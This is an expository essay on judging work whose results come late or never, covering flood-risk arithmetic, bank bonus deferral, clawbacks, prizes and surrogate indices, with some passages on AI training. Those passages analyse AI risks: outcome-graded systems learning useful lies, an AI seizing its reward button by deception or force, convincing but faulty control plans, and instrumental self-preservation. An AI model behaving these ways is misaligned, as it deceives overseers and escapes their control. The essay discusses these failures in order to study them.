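# Tasks whose success is revealed only long after completion, or never

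## Why some work is finished before anyone can tell whether it succeeded

In many kinds of work, people finish a job years before anyone can tell whether they did it well. A scientist proposes an explanation for a disease, a fund manager buys a share, a board chooses a strategy, or an official drafts a policy. Soon afterward, somebody has to decide whether to pay for the work, publish it, promote its author or order more of it. The evidence needed to judge the work often does not exist yet, and sometimes nobody will ever see it. Managers, investors and research funders have long faced this problem. AI developers now face it too, because one of their main ways of improving a system at a task is to let it try many times and score each attempt.

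A task is a piece of work with an aim. An episode is one run of a task, with a start, an end and a grade. The grade is the judgment of that run, such as a mark, a payment, or a pass or fail. The outcome is the effect in the world that the work is meant to have. The horizon is the time between finishing the work and being able to observe its outcome. A proxy is something measurable at or soon after completion that stands in for the outcome.

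Suppose a city council asks an adviser whether to build a flood barrier on its river. After two months, the adviser hands in a memo recommending a barrier high enough to hold back a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The episode ends there. The outcome is whether the city stays dry at a price worth paying, and the horizon runs until a flood of that size comes. Until then, the council can either wait or grade the adviser by proxies, such as whether the adviser used the whole river record, whether the calculations are right, and whether the councillors found the memo convincing.

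### Why AI developers like episodes

The word "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, which means training a system by letting it try actions and strengthening those that earned more reward, where reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines an episode as a stretch of interaction that ends in a special "terminal state", after which everything resets and the next run begins independently of how the last one ended. If the run ends at step T, the system's total score, which the chapter calls the return, is in the simplest case the sum of the rewards along the way:

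G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

In chess, the designers give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The last move ends the episode and settles the outcome, so there is no wait for the result. The chapter warns that the system should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for taking pieces, it may learn to take pieces and lose the game. A chess programmer can follow this advice, but the council cannot, because the outcome is not yet settled on the day of the handover. Anything it rewards that day is a stand-in for success, as captured pieces are in chess.

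In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that we should expect advanced AI to be a growing collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", rather than a single powerful agent with aims of its own. His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the text in another language. In a talk of the same title, Drexler (2018) pointed out that a translator does better the more it knows about history, chemistry and human motives, but that this knowledge doesn't widen the task.

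Part of the appeal of bounded tasks is safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal later. Drexler replied that this argument depends on a goal that extends into the indefinite future. A system that only has to produce one sentence of French gains nothing by continuing to run afterward. With bounded objectives, he wrote, remote and long-term effects "contribute no value", so training does not push a system to plan for them. Another advantage is that developers can test a stable product for a specific job at length before they release it, and can pool what many copies learn in use.

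All this assumes that someone can grade the task when it ends. A bilingual reader can grade a translation the same afternoon, but the value of the adviser's flood memo depends on what happens after it is delivered. The memo is still a bounded task, with two months, a fixed fee and a definite last page, and Drexler held that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in this way. The boundary gives a system no reason to scheme about the next decade, but it also means that the grade can't reflect what happens in that decade.

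For long-range strategy, Drexler proposed that AI systems lay out options with their costs, benefits and risks, and that people choose among them, though he granted that criteria for human approval may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He also proposed training advisory systems to give the advice that would produce the best results if the client followed it, so that the system has no reason to manipulate the client into following it. That is a good rule, but a trainer who must grade the advice when it is delivered can only guess at its results. Drexler would break very large undertakings into parts. Biomedical research, for example, becomes running experiments, modeling cells, managing projects and allocating money. Many of these parts end with a result that someone can check, but others still take a long time to judge, above all deciding which line of research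 deserves the money.

### How the outcome goes missing

The most obvious reason is delay. Walls (2016) observed in *What's a Good Decision?*, a one-page note for managers, that people commonly judge a decision by its results, although they want a verdict now and the results may appear much later. This delay is routine in research. When a laboratory publishes evidence that a certain protein drives a disease, journal editors and grant committees judge the work within a year or two, but it may take another ten or fifteen to learn whether a drug aimed at that protein helps patients.

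For the flood memo one can calculate the delay. People call a flood with a 1% annual chance a "hundred-year flood", which misleads them. The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *Floods*, explains that such floods can come two years running, since every year begins with the same 1% chance. A year therefore passes without one with probability 0.99, and ten years pass without one with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 0.904. The chance that at least one such flood tests the advice is what remains:

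- within 10 years, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%
- within 25 years, 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%

*Probability of Natural Hazard Event Occurrence for Various Periods of Time*, a table from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), gives an event with a 1% annual probability a 39% chance of occurring within 50 years and a 63% chance within a century. A council that built a barrier against such an event would have to wait 69 years for an even chance of seeing it tested.

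Even after the outcome is known, luck can obscure whether the work was good. Suppose an investment analyst recommends a share that, on the best possible estimate, has a 60% chance of doubling and a 40% chance of halving. On average $100 becomes $140, so the advice is excellent, even though it loses the client half the money four times in ten. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses the poker term "resulting" for the mistake of judging such advice by its outcome. The right play in poker may have only a 51% chance of winning. A poker player plays thousands of hands, over which better choices earn more, but someone who advises on mergers or wars may advise on only five.

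A city sees only one history of its river, and that history unfolds slowly. Suppose a barrier costs $200 million and would prevent $2 billion of damage whenever a flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year came, leaving aside the rarer floods that would overtop it. It would save an average of $20 million a year, or $500 million over 25 years, so the adviser was right to recommend it. Yet there is a 78% chance that no such flood comes in those 25 years. A council that looked only at what had happened would then conclude that it had wasted its money, and a rival adviser who had told it to save the $200 million would look prudent.

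An early flood would not settle everything either. If it came in the third year, the barrier would have paid for itself, but the flood would also raise doubts about the 1% figure. Hydrologists estimate the level of a 1% flood from past records, and USGS notes that the estimate changes as new data arrive, especially after a huge flood. A flood with a true 1% chance each year has about a 3% chance of occurring within three years, so the council could not tell from one flood whether it had been unlucky or the adviser had underestimated the river.

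Even a prompt result untouched by luck would leave out something that the grade needs, namely what the other choice would have brought. A firm with money for one product launch picks the cheaper of two candidates and earns a modest profit. Whether that was good strategy depends on what the other product would have earned, and no one has that figure. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the problem its standard form. Let u be the thing acted upon, t the action taken and c the alternative. There are two possible responses, Yₜ(u) and Y꜀(u), and the effect of the action is the difference between them:

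Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

Nobody can observe how the same unit responds to both a treatment and its alternative, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic program and then takes a test. The score the child would have earned under the old program that same year cannot be observed.

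Holland described two ways to infer a cause when no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, and both rest on assumptions that no one can test. A scientist may assume that a thing behaves the same way every time, as most people do when they flick a switch and conclude that it turned on the light. A statistician may give up on the single case and compare averages, for example by teaching some children the new way and others the old. Neither method is much use to a firm choosing between two products, because its market will have changed before it could try the second, and there is no large group of identical firms to average over.

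The memo is easier to judge if the flood arrives and the barrier holds. Engineers can then measure the height of the water, compare it with the ground behind the wall, and say with some confidence which streets would have flooded. This is close to the light switch example, except that families and businesses may have moved in behind the barrier who would otherwise have stayed away. In that case, some of the damage the barrier prevented is damage it had made possible. Nor will anyone see what the city would have gained by spending the $200 million on moving houses off the low ground.

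Sometimes there is no result to see. The client may ignore the advice. A ministry that shelves a report on pensions learns how its own plan fared, but not how the rejected one would have done. The result may come too late for any grader to see, as with a nuclear waste store designed to stay sealed for ten thousand years. Or the work may succeed by preventing something. Drexler mentions American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which contemplates swift and overwhelming counterstrikes. No president has ever ordered one. The absence of an attack would look the same whether the policy deterred one or no enemy ever meant to attack.

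Each of these can happen to the memo. The council may file it and do nothing. The flood may not come while the barrier lasts, since there is a 37% chance of no such flood even in a century. And if the barrier does hold back a flood, most of the people behind it may never learn how high the river rose.

The memo has all four problems, to different degrees. Delay is the worst, and it creates the chance that the advice will never be tested. Because of luck, what the council sees in the first few decades depends more on the weather than on the quality of the advice. The missing comparison is a mild problem when judging what the water would have done otherwise, and a severe one when judging what the money could have done elsewhere. These problems don't make the memo bad, or even hard to do well, but no flood has tested it when the adviser asks for payment.

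### Four views of what to do

People who have thought about grading such work disagree about how the council should do it. Some would have it wait and base the grade, or a good part of the fee, on what finally happens to the city. Others would score early measures that predict the late result, such as whether the barrier came in at the cost the adviser had forecast and how it held up in smaller floods. A third group would have competent judges grade the memo itself at the handover, based on its data, alternatives and reasoning. Pessimists hold that any criterion the council can check at the handover will mislead it, because advisers, human or AI, will learn to satisfy the criterion whether or not the city stays dry.

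## The case for rewarding work when its result is known

A council that waits can grade its adviser by whether the city flooded, which requires no knowledge of hydrology. The adviser can't improve that grade with a handsome memo or a confident manner, though either may win over a committee.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for training AI with outcome-based feedback, in which the grade depends on what happens after people use the work. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Raters who don't know a subject well go by fluency, confidence and length, so the training can reward an answer for sounding competent. Kazeev and Phan would rather judge a business plan by whether it produces a viable business, and a medical recommendation by what happens to the patient, because an outcome, "unlike a rater, cannot be flattered".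 They would fix the measures before the work starts.

Rewarding work once its result is known also requires little expertise from the evaluator. A board that knows nothing about marketing will eventually notice if its new head of marketing brings in no customers. But the board would need somebody who understands marketing about as well as the new head does to judge that person's plan in advance. Such evaluators are already hard to find for the work of surgeons and lawyers, and they are harder to find for an AI system that knows more than anyone available to check it.

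Somebody still has to choose which result counts. Kazeev and Phan point out that one could score educational advice on the student's later earnings, on autonomy or on civic cohesion, and they leave that choice to the user. They also concede that a system graded purely on outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. Patients who believe too strongly in a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, so a system scored on their health would be rewarded for exaggerating the treatment's benefits. They would therefore make honesty a fixed limit on what the system may do, even when a lie would improve the result.

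### A button that someone presses a year later

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an extreme version of the idea. He imagines an AI whose reward comes from a physical button on a wall. Its developers first let it learn how the world works. Then they press the button a few times while it watches, so that it comes to want the button pressed, much as a person comes to want an addictive drug. They also build up a record of pressing it when they said they would.

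The owner can now offer the AI a deal, giving it a bank account holding $100,000 and telling it to make money. The owner will press the button only after withdrawing $1 billion from that account and then spending another year checking for lawbreaking or "funny business". The owner alone decides what counts as funny business, so the AI should ask beforehand if it is unsure.

The terms guard against several kinds of cheating. Because the owner has to withdraw the money, a forged bank statement earns the AI no reward. The extra year gives the police, or an angry public, time to expose what the owner's lawyers and accountants missed. The owner never writes down a full definition of misconduct, so the AI has no wording to search for loopholes. Byrnes stresses that the owner needs no particular skill at overseeing an AI, only the ability to hire competent people for fairly basic checks.

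Byrnes argues that an AI would not need to attempt such a task thousands of times to learn from the reward. He compares it to a person, who needs to taste a delicious restaurant meal only once to become very good at getting back to that restaurant, including booking a table and finding the right bus. The argument assumes an AI that can already plan, so that the late reward only has to direct its abilities toward a goal.

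Byrnes nevertheless calls the scheme a terrible plan. The AI wants the button pressed and doesn't care whether its owner prospers, so once it can deceive or overpower people, it will do better by seizing the button. He admits that an AI able to make $1 billion on its own may be close to being able to do this, and suggests a successful app as a more modest task. The scheme also gives up the safety that Drexler saw in bounded tasks, because a system rewarded for what happens a year after it finishes has a reason to influence events during that year.

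His other worry is about grading. Suppose the owner asks for a plan to keep future AI systems under control and promises to press the button if the plan is good. Experts already disagree sharply about what a good plan would look like, and the AI could produce one that convinces the owner but fails. The billion-dollar version works because anyone can verify the result by checking a bank balance, but with the plan, the owner can only judge a document.

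### How to hold a reward back

Delaying part of a bonus is a much older version of the button. The employer announces the award now and pays it in installments, each of which "vests", or becomes the employee's to keep, on a set date. If the work turns out badly, the employer can cancel the installments that have not yet vested. British banks call this malus. Clawback means recovering money the employee has already received. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) notes that companies' clawback policies usually allow both. Cancelling is far easier because the company still has the money, while a clawback means collecting from someone who may have spent it or left the firm.

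British bank regulation has the most developed rules for deferring bonuses, which cover "material risk takers", staff whose decisions could seriously affect the bank's risk. Until October 2025, banks had to spread part of a top executive's bonus over at least seven years, and none of that part could vest before the third year. Shares then had to be held for another six to twelve months. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the change as a cut from eight years to four, with part-payment from the first year.

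The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), the policy statement that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) issued with the Financial Conduct Authority, contains the detail. The four-year minimum now applies to senior managers and other risk takers alike, though a bank may choose a longer one. The bank must defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that. On a bonus of £1 million the sum works out as follows:

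- 40% of the first £660,000 = £264,000
- 60% of the remaining £340,000 = £204,000
- total deferred = £468,000, or £117,000 a year for four years

Under the previous rules the bank would have deferred £600,000. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the new rules became compulsory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose year follows the calendar, but banks could apply them sooner, even to old awards that had not yet vested.

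The regulators had evidence for choosing four years. The PRA examined how long bad results took to come to light after people in banks made risky decisions. In recent years 70% had surfaced within four years, but fewer than half within three, the wait one respondent had asked for. The other 30% of known failures took longer, and the figures can't include failures that nobody has discovered yet. The regulators rely on other powers for these late cases. Banks should freeze vesting for anyone under investigation, and they may cut a person's other unvested awards even if the misconduct happened in a different year.

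In the United States the main instrument is a clawback. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, created Rule 10D-1 in its *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022). Under the rule, stock exchanges must require every listed company to have a recovery policy. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, companies had to adopt one by 1 December 2023.

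Recovery begins when a company must make an accounting restatement, which corrects financial results it has already published. The company recalculates each executive officer's incentive pay on the corrected figures for the three completed fiscal years before the date it had to prepare the restatement, and it recovers any excess. If a finance chief received a $2 million bonus tied to a profit target, and the bonus would have been $1.4 million on the corrected profit, the company must recover $600,000.

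Rule 10D-1 makes executives repay even if they had nothing to do with the error, because, the SEC reasoned, the money should never have left the shareholders. An older law makes only the chief executive and chief financial officer repay, and only when misconduct led to the restatement. Rule 10D-1 also forbids companies from indemnifying executives against the loss, according to the text reproduced by the accounting firm PwC.

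The rule is severe, but it reaches only a small part of what can go wrong. Mondaq, a legal news service, lists pay that may escape it, including salary, bonuses tied only to operational targets, and shares that vest with time alone. More importantly, the rule corrects only mistaken measurements, so an executive who makes a ruinous acquisition and reports it accurately keeps the bonus.

A prize sponsor names a result in advance and pays nothing until someone achieves it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree, with a voyage to the West Indies as the test. John Harrison, a clockmaker, sent a watch to Jamaica in 1761, and it passed easily. The Board of Longitude, which judged the entries, suspected luck and demanded a second voyage, and later required his drawings and copies of the watch. It paid him £10,000 in 1765. Parliament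 paid most of the rest in 1773, when Harrison was 80.

A prize needs a target that someone can write down beforehand, but retroactive funding does not. A funder reviews finished work and pays for whatever proved useful. The main trial is at Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and depends on free software written by outsiders. Its founders and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed the scheme in 2021, arguing that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful.

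### What the wait costs

Money later is worth less than money now. If someone discounts the future at a rate r each year, a payment of 100 that arrives after n years is worth

100 ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

At a 10% annual discount rate, 100 paid in seven years is worth 51 today, so an employer would have to promise 195 to leave a worker as well off as with 100 now. At 20%, a rate that fits someone with expensive debts, the delayed 100 is worth 28 and the employer would have to promise 358.

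The same calculation works for the British reform. On the £1 million bonus, the old rules deferred £600,000 in five yearly payments from year three to year seven, which at a 10% discount rate were worth about £376,000 on the day of the award. The new rules defer £468,000, worth about £371,000. The banker therefore loses about £97,000 in value to deferral, down from £224,000. A bank that wants to attract staff has to make up that loss, and one way is to pay higher salaries, which later results can't reduce. The regulators said they wanted to keep British banks competitive and hoped the shorter wait would help reverse a drift toward fixed pay. In the European Union, banks typically defer bonuses for three to five years, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

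Luck makes delayed payment more expensive. Suppose work has a 60% chance of paying off, like the share recommendation described earlier. A worker paid only on success, seven years later, needs a promise of about 325 to match 100 today at a 10% discount rate, because 100 ÷ 0.6 × 1.95 = 325. That figure assumes the worker doesn't mind the risk. Most people do mind when their income is at stake, so they will want more or choose safer work. A large company can average its luck over hundreds of projects, which an employee can't do in one career. Paying a fixed fee therefore puts the risk on the company, which can bear it better, but it weakens the worker's reason to care about the result. Economists have long treated this as a trade-off between insurance and incentives, and changing the payment date doesn't remove it.

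The flood adviser shows how bad it can get. Suppose the council promises $100 on the day the barrier first holds back a 1% flood. If the barrier is certain to hold and lasts forever, the promise is worth, on average, the yearly chance divided by the sum of that chance and the discount rate:

100 × 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10) = 9

So the consultant would need a promise of $1.1 million to match a fee of $100,000 today. A sensible consultant would refuse that contract, and a council shouldn't offer it, because the consultant would probably never receive the money.

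Somebody also has to pay for the work before its result is known. The bankers have salaries, and Harrison lived partly on advances that the Board of Longitude began granting him in 1737, so the longitude prize was in practice part prize and part research budget. People without savings or backers can't compete for pure prizes. Retroactive funding has the same weakness. Its supporters hope that investors will pay for projects early in return for a share of any later award, but those investors would have to guess which projects will succeed, which is the judgment the funder wanted to avoid. An AI doesn't need an income, but its owner has to find the $100,000 and the cost of the computing, and gets no grade to learn from until the end.

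The worker must also believe the promise. Byrnes quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagined an AI worrying that its operator would change his mind, raise the bar or fail to notice that it had done its part. Harrison faced similar problems. The longer the wait, the more chances the payer has to do any of these things, or to go bankrupt.

### What happened when people tried it

Companies have so far taken back pay under Rule 10D-1 in very few cases. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counted 235 companies that flagged the correction of an error in their accounts in 2025. Ninety ticked the box for an analysis of whether executives owed money, and eight invoked their clawback policies, up from two in 2024. These counts don't show whether the rule deters bad accounting, because a rule that deterred it completely would also produce few clawbacks.

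Better evidence comes from American companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the rule existed. Earlier researchers had found that those companies restated their accounts less often afterward. Managers can raise a year's profit through accounting estimates, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015), writing in *The Accounting Review*, found that after companies adopted clawbacks, managers used the first method less and the second more, and the total did not fall. The companies that cut real spending reported better returns and their shares did better for a while, but the pattern reversed after three years.

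This finding casts doubt on the idea that the threat of repayment will make managers think long-term. A restatement can correct a dishonest estimate, but no auditor will restate the accounts because a company did too little research. Managers moved to a kind of manipulation that the clawback didn't cover. This may well have done more harm, since a company can correct a false estimate later but often can't revive an abandoned research program. The companies had chosen to adopt clawbacks, so other changes in how they were run may explain part of the shift.

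Tying pay to a longer period has done better. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal studied shareholder votes on about 800 proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term performance, held at American companies between 1997 and 2012. Companies that adopt such pay may be better run to begin with, so Flammer and Bansal compared proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. Whether a proposal gets 51% or 49% of the vote is close to chance, so the comparison resembles an experiment. Narrowly passing a proposal raised a company's share price by about 1% on the day of the vote. In later years, these companies earned higher operating profits and invested more in innovation and in relations with employees and other stakeholders.

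The design is strong, but its results apply only to companies where shareholders split almost evenly. Long-term pay in these proposals mostly meant shares and options, whose value depends on the whole market as well as on the executive. Executives paid this way have also been found to trim investment when their shares are about to vest. The rise in share price on the day of the vote reflected investors' guess about the future, although later profits supported it.

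Optimism's funding rounds are the best test of whether judges find it easier to assess work in hindsight. The first round, in 2021, shared $1 million among 58 projects. The third, whose results came out in January 2024, shared 30 million of the network's own tokens, worth around $100 million at the time, among 501 projects. The judges were 146 people whom the community had entrusted with votes. They proposed an amount for each project they chose to assess. A project needed votes from at least 17 judges, and the median of the proposed amounts determined its share.

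The judges had a few weeks to assess more than 600 projects. No one could look closely at more than a fraction of them, so a well-known project had a better chance of getting the 17 votes it needed than an obscure one that others relied on. For the fourth round, later in 2024, Optimism asked judges to vote on how much weight to give measures such as the number of transactions and the fees a project had generated, instead of voting on the projects themselves. A formula then used those weights to divide 10 million tokens among the projects.

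This made the work manageable, but it changed what the grade measured. The network records how many people used a piece of software, but not whether they would have used something else if it had never existed. Project teams could also inflate transaction counts by making transactions themselves, so some measures counted only users there was reason to trust. Looking back removed the need to predict, but the judges still lacked Holland's missing comparison and had to choose among proxies.

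The most encouraging evidence for patience comes from a scheme that funded scientists up front. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Scientists it drops still get reduced funding for a period. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, have shorter review cycles and require scientists to promise results in advance, and a scientist whose project fails is unlikely to get a renewal.

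HHMI selects outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group and compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI's scientists also moved into newer lines of research and failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had published before their appointment.

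The extra failures make the result more believable, because people who take more risks should have both more hits and more flops. The economists couldn't separate the effect of the longer horizon from that of the freedom or the money, since HHMI provides all three, and matching on past records can't rule out that HHMI's selectors spotted promise that the records didn't show. Still, HHMI avoided most of the drawbacks described above by paying its scientists throughout, carrying the risk of failure itself, and postponing only the evaluation. But five years is too short for the results of medical research to be known, so its reviewers had to decide whom to keep from what they could already see.

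## The case for scoring early measures that predict the result

A bank that makes thirty-year loans can judge its loan officers without waiting thirty years, because its records show how often past borrowers who missed payments in the first year went on to default. People who favor early measures think much other waiting is just as unnecessary. If the work's whole effect on the late result already shows in things a grader can measure after a year, the grader only needs to know how those measures predict the result.

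Statisticians call a proxy of this kind a surrogate. Education researchers have long used test scores this way. They estimate how much a smaller class raises scores, look up how much more people with higher scores earn as adults, and multiply the two. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) turns this approach into a general method that combines many early measures, and explains what has to be true for it to work.

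### Learning the link from old cases

The method needs two sets of records. The first comes from a new experiment and shows who got the treatment and how everyone did on the early measures, but the late outcome hasn't happened yet. The second covers people from years ago and shows their early measures and late outcomes. It needn't show whether anyone was treated.

Let S be the early measures, Y the late outcome and W the treatment, with W = 1 for people who got it and W = 0 for people who didn't. The analyst first uses the old records to work out the average late outcome of people with each pattern of early measures:

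μ(s) = average of Y among people in the old records with S = s

This prediction, μ, is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates μ for everybody in the new experiment, averages it among the treated and among the controls, and takes the difference:

estimated effect = average μ(S) of the treated − average μ(S) of the controls

Suppose we want to predict how many participants in a job program for unemployed people will be working in ten years. In old records, 20% of people who didn't work in the first year were working after ten years, and the share rose by 8 percentage points for each quarter worked in that first year. The program's participants worked an average of 2.5 quarters in their first year, and the control group worked 2.0.

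- treated: 0.20 + 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.40
- controls: 0.20 + 0.08 × 2.0 = 0.36

The predicted gain is 4 percentage points, nine years before anyone can check it.

### What has to be true

Random assignment ensures that the two groups were alike at the start. The method then needs two more assumptions. The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first in 1989, for clinical trials. It requires that once we know a person's early measures, learning whether that person was treated tells us nothing more about the late outcome. Written with the symbol ⊥ for "is independent of" and a bar for "given", that is

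Y ⊥ W | S (surrogacy)

The second assumption is that the link between early measures and late outcome is the same in the old records as in the new experiment. If P marks which set of records a person belongs to,

Y ⊥ P | S (comparability)

Analysts usually apply both assumptions among people with the same background, such as age and schooling, which I leave out of the symbols.

We want the average of Y among the treated, which nobody has observed. We can get it by first averaging Y among treated people with the same S, and then averaging over the values of S that treated people have. By surrogacy, treated people with a given S have the same average Y as everyone in the experiment with that S. By comparability, this average is also the same in the old records, where it is μ(S). So the average of Y among the treated equals the average of μ(S) among the treated. The same holds for the controls,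 and subtracting their average from the treated average gives the effect.

If the job program also gives participants a certificate that employers value, and the certificate raises their chance of working in ten years by 3 points however much they worked in the first year, the program's true gain is 7 points. The index still predicts 4, because it counts only quarters worked. Surrogacy fails because, among people who worked three quarters in the first year, 47% of those in the program will be working in ten years, compared with 44% of those outside it. A funder relying on the index would choose a rival program with a true gain of 5 points instead of this one.

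Adding the certificate to S fixes this only if some people in the old records held one. If the certificate is new, those records can't show how it relates to the result.

The error can also run the other way, even when the program works only through early employment. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a small example. Let U be something nobody measures, say motivation, and let

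S = W + U and Y = S + U

The treatment raises S by 1, which raises Y by 1, so the true effect is 1. Suppose the old records come from people who were never treated. For them, S is U and Y is 2U, so everyone's late outcome is twice their early measure. The index learned from these records predicts an effect of 2. This is too high because half of the link between early and late success in the records comes from motivation, which the program doesn't change.

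In *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, World Bank economist David McKenzie describes how a surrogate index could mislead about wage subsidies for young women in Jordan, a policy he has studied. Suppose some women would work anyway, some would never work, and some work only while an employer gets a subsidy. In old social security records, most women who have jobs at 23 still have them at 30, because those records are full of women who would work anyway. The subsidy raises employment at 23 only in the third group, who stop working when it ends. An index based on the old records would therefore predict a lasting gain that never comes. McKenzie would trust the index more if it used several rounds of data, including some from after the subsidy ended, and also covered hours, wages and attitudes to work.

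Using more measures also helps because most measures are noisy. Written and oral exams, for example, both capture a student's skill imperfectly. In the simplest model in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026), noise shrinks the predicted effect toward zero. If each measure contains as much noise as signal, and the noise is unrelated across measures, an index built from k measures recovers a fraction k ÷ (k + 1) of the true effect. One measure recovers half, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%.

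Combining several measures also gives some protection against work that raises one measure without improving the outcome. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who don't want the product, so an index that includes time spent on the seller's website will rate it lower than clicks alone would. This helps somewhat once people are paid by the measure and start looking for the equivalent of clickbait, though how much is a separate question.

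### Nine years of results from six quarters

In the late 1980s California ran a job assistance program for welfare recipients called Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN). Researchers assigned people to it at random and had employment records for the next nine years. In Riverside County, where staff urged participants to take any job they could find, 4,405 people were in the program and 1,040 in the control group. Over the nine years the program raised average employment by 6.4 points.

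Athey and colleagues asked whether someone could have known this sooner. They set aside the late results for Riverside and used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as historical data, ignoring which of them had been in the program. They used these records to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict average employment over nine years, then applied the prediction to Riverside. For comparison, they also calculated the estimate an analyst would get by assuming that the average gain so far would last. All figures below are in percentage points, and the gain to be predicted was 6.4.

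| Quarters of data | Gain so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the gain so far was nearly double the true gain, because the program's effect was large at first and then faded. An analyst relying on the gain so far would have needed more than six years of data to get within two standard errors of the true gain. A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance puts into an estimate. The index came close to the true gain after six quarters. It did about as well on earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

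This is impressive, but the target was easier than it sounds because average employment over nine years includes the first six quarters, which the analyst has already seen. A gain of 11.7 points over six of the 36 quarters adds about 2 points to the nine-year average, so nearly a third of the 6.4 points was already known. Lal and colleagues returned to GAIN with a harder target, employment in the ninth year alone. They used 16 to 32 quarters of early data, and the index got closer to the truth as they added quarters and kinds of measure.

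The best-known claim about GAIN, that the index cut the standard error by 35%, comes from the 2019 version of *The Surrogate Index*. In that version, Athey, Chetty and colleagues learned the prediction from Riverside's own participants, so comparability held by design. Six quarters of data gave an estimate of 6.7 points with a standard error of 0.7, while the full nine years gave 6.4 with a standard error of 1.1. In the 2025 version, which uses a prediction learned in the other counties, the standard error falls by about half, from 1.2 to 0.6.

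A prediction can be more precise than the measured outcome because, over nine years, people fall ill, move away and lose jobs for reasons unconnected with the program, which adds noise to the comparison. If the program worked by putting people on a different path in the first few quarters, the later data contain nothing more about the program, and it is better to discard them. This argument depends on surrogacy. The standard error measures only chance, so it would be just as small if surrogacy failed, for example because the program had handed out a valuable certificate that the index left out.

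Athey and colleagues had the late results, so they could check their assumptions. Surrogacy passed with six quarters of data. Among Riverside people with the same background and the same record over the first six quarters, those in the program differed from the controls by 0.4 points in later employment, which could easily be chance. With only three quarters of data, the difference was 2.4 points and surrogacy failed. Comparability failed even with six quarters, since people in Riverside ended up 1.1 points below people elsewhere with the same early record, too large a gap to attribute to chance.

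The estimate was still good because a gap that is the same for everyone lowers the figures for the treated and control groups equally, so it disappears when the analyst subtracts one from the other. A failure of comparability biases the estimate when the gap is wider for people with the kinds of early record that the program produces. The method can therefore work despite some failures of its assumptions, but we know that it did in Riverside only because somebody waited nine years for the results.

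Without that wait, an analyst cannot test either assumption, because no one in the data has both a known treatment and a known late outcome. The results also depend heavily on both assumptions. If one drops surrogacy and allows the program any direct effect, six quarters of data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Dropping comparability instead gives a range from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4.

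The 2019 version suggests checking the index's predictions as results arrive. An index built on six quarters of data predicts results for years two, three and four as well as year nine, and in Riverside those early predictions were close. An analyst who sees this by year four has better reason to believe the year-nine prediction. Such checks catch large errors more easily than small ones. In an experiment on 64,000 customers, Chen found that the index could be off by 25% and usually still pass a statistical check.

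### Which work it suits

Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a public library of indices that records which early measures matched the late results of which programs, because they don't expect anyone to accept surrogacy based on one study. If six quarters of employment data turn out to be enough for many job programs, researchers can reasonably rely on them for the next one. GAIN itself provides a little evidence for this. The index learned in Riverside, applied to the other three counties, correctly ranked Los Angeles last for earnings gains and Riverside first.

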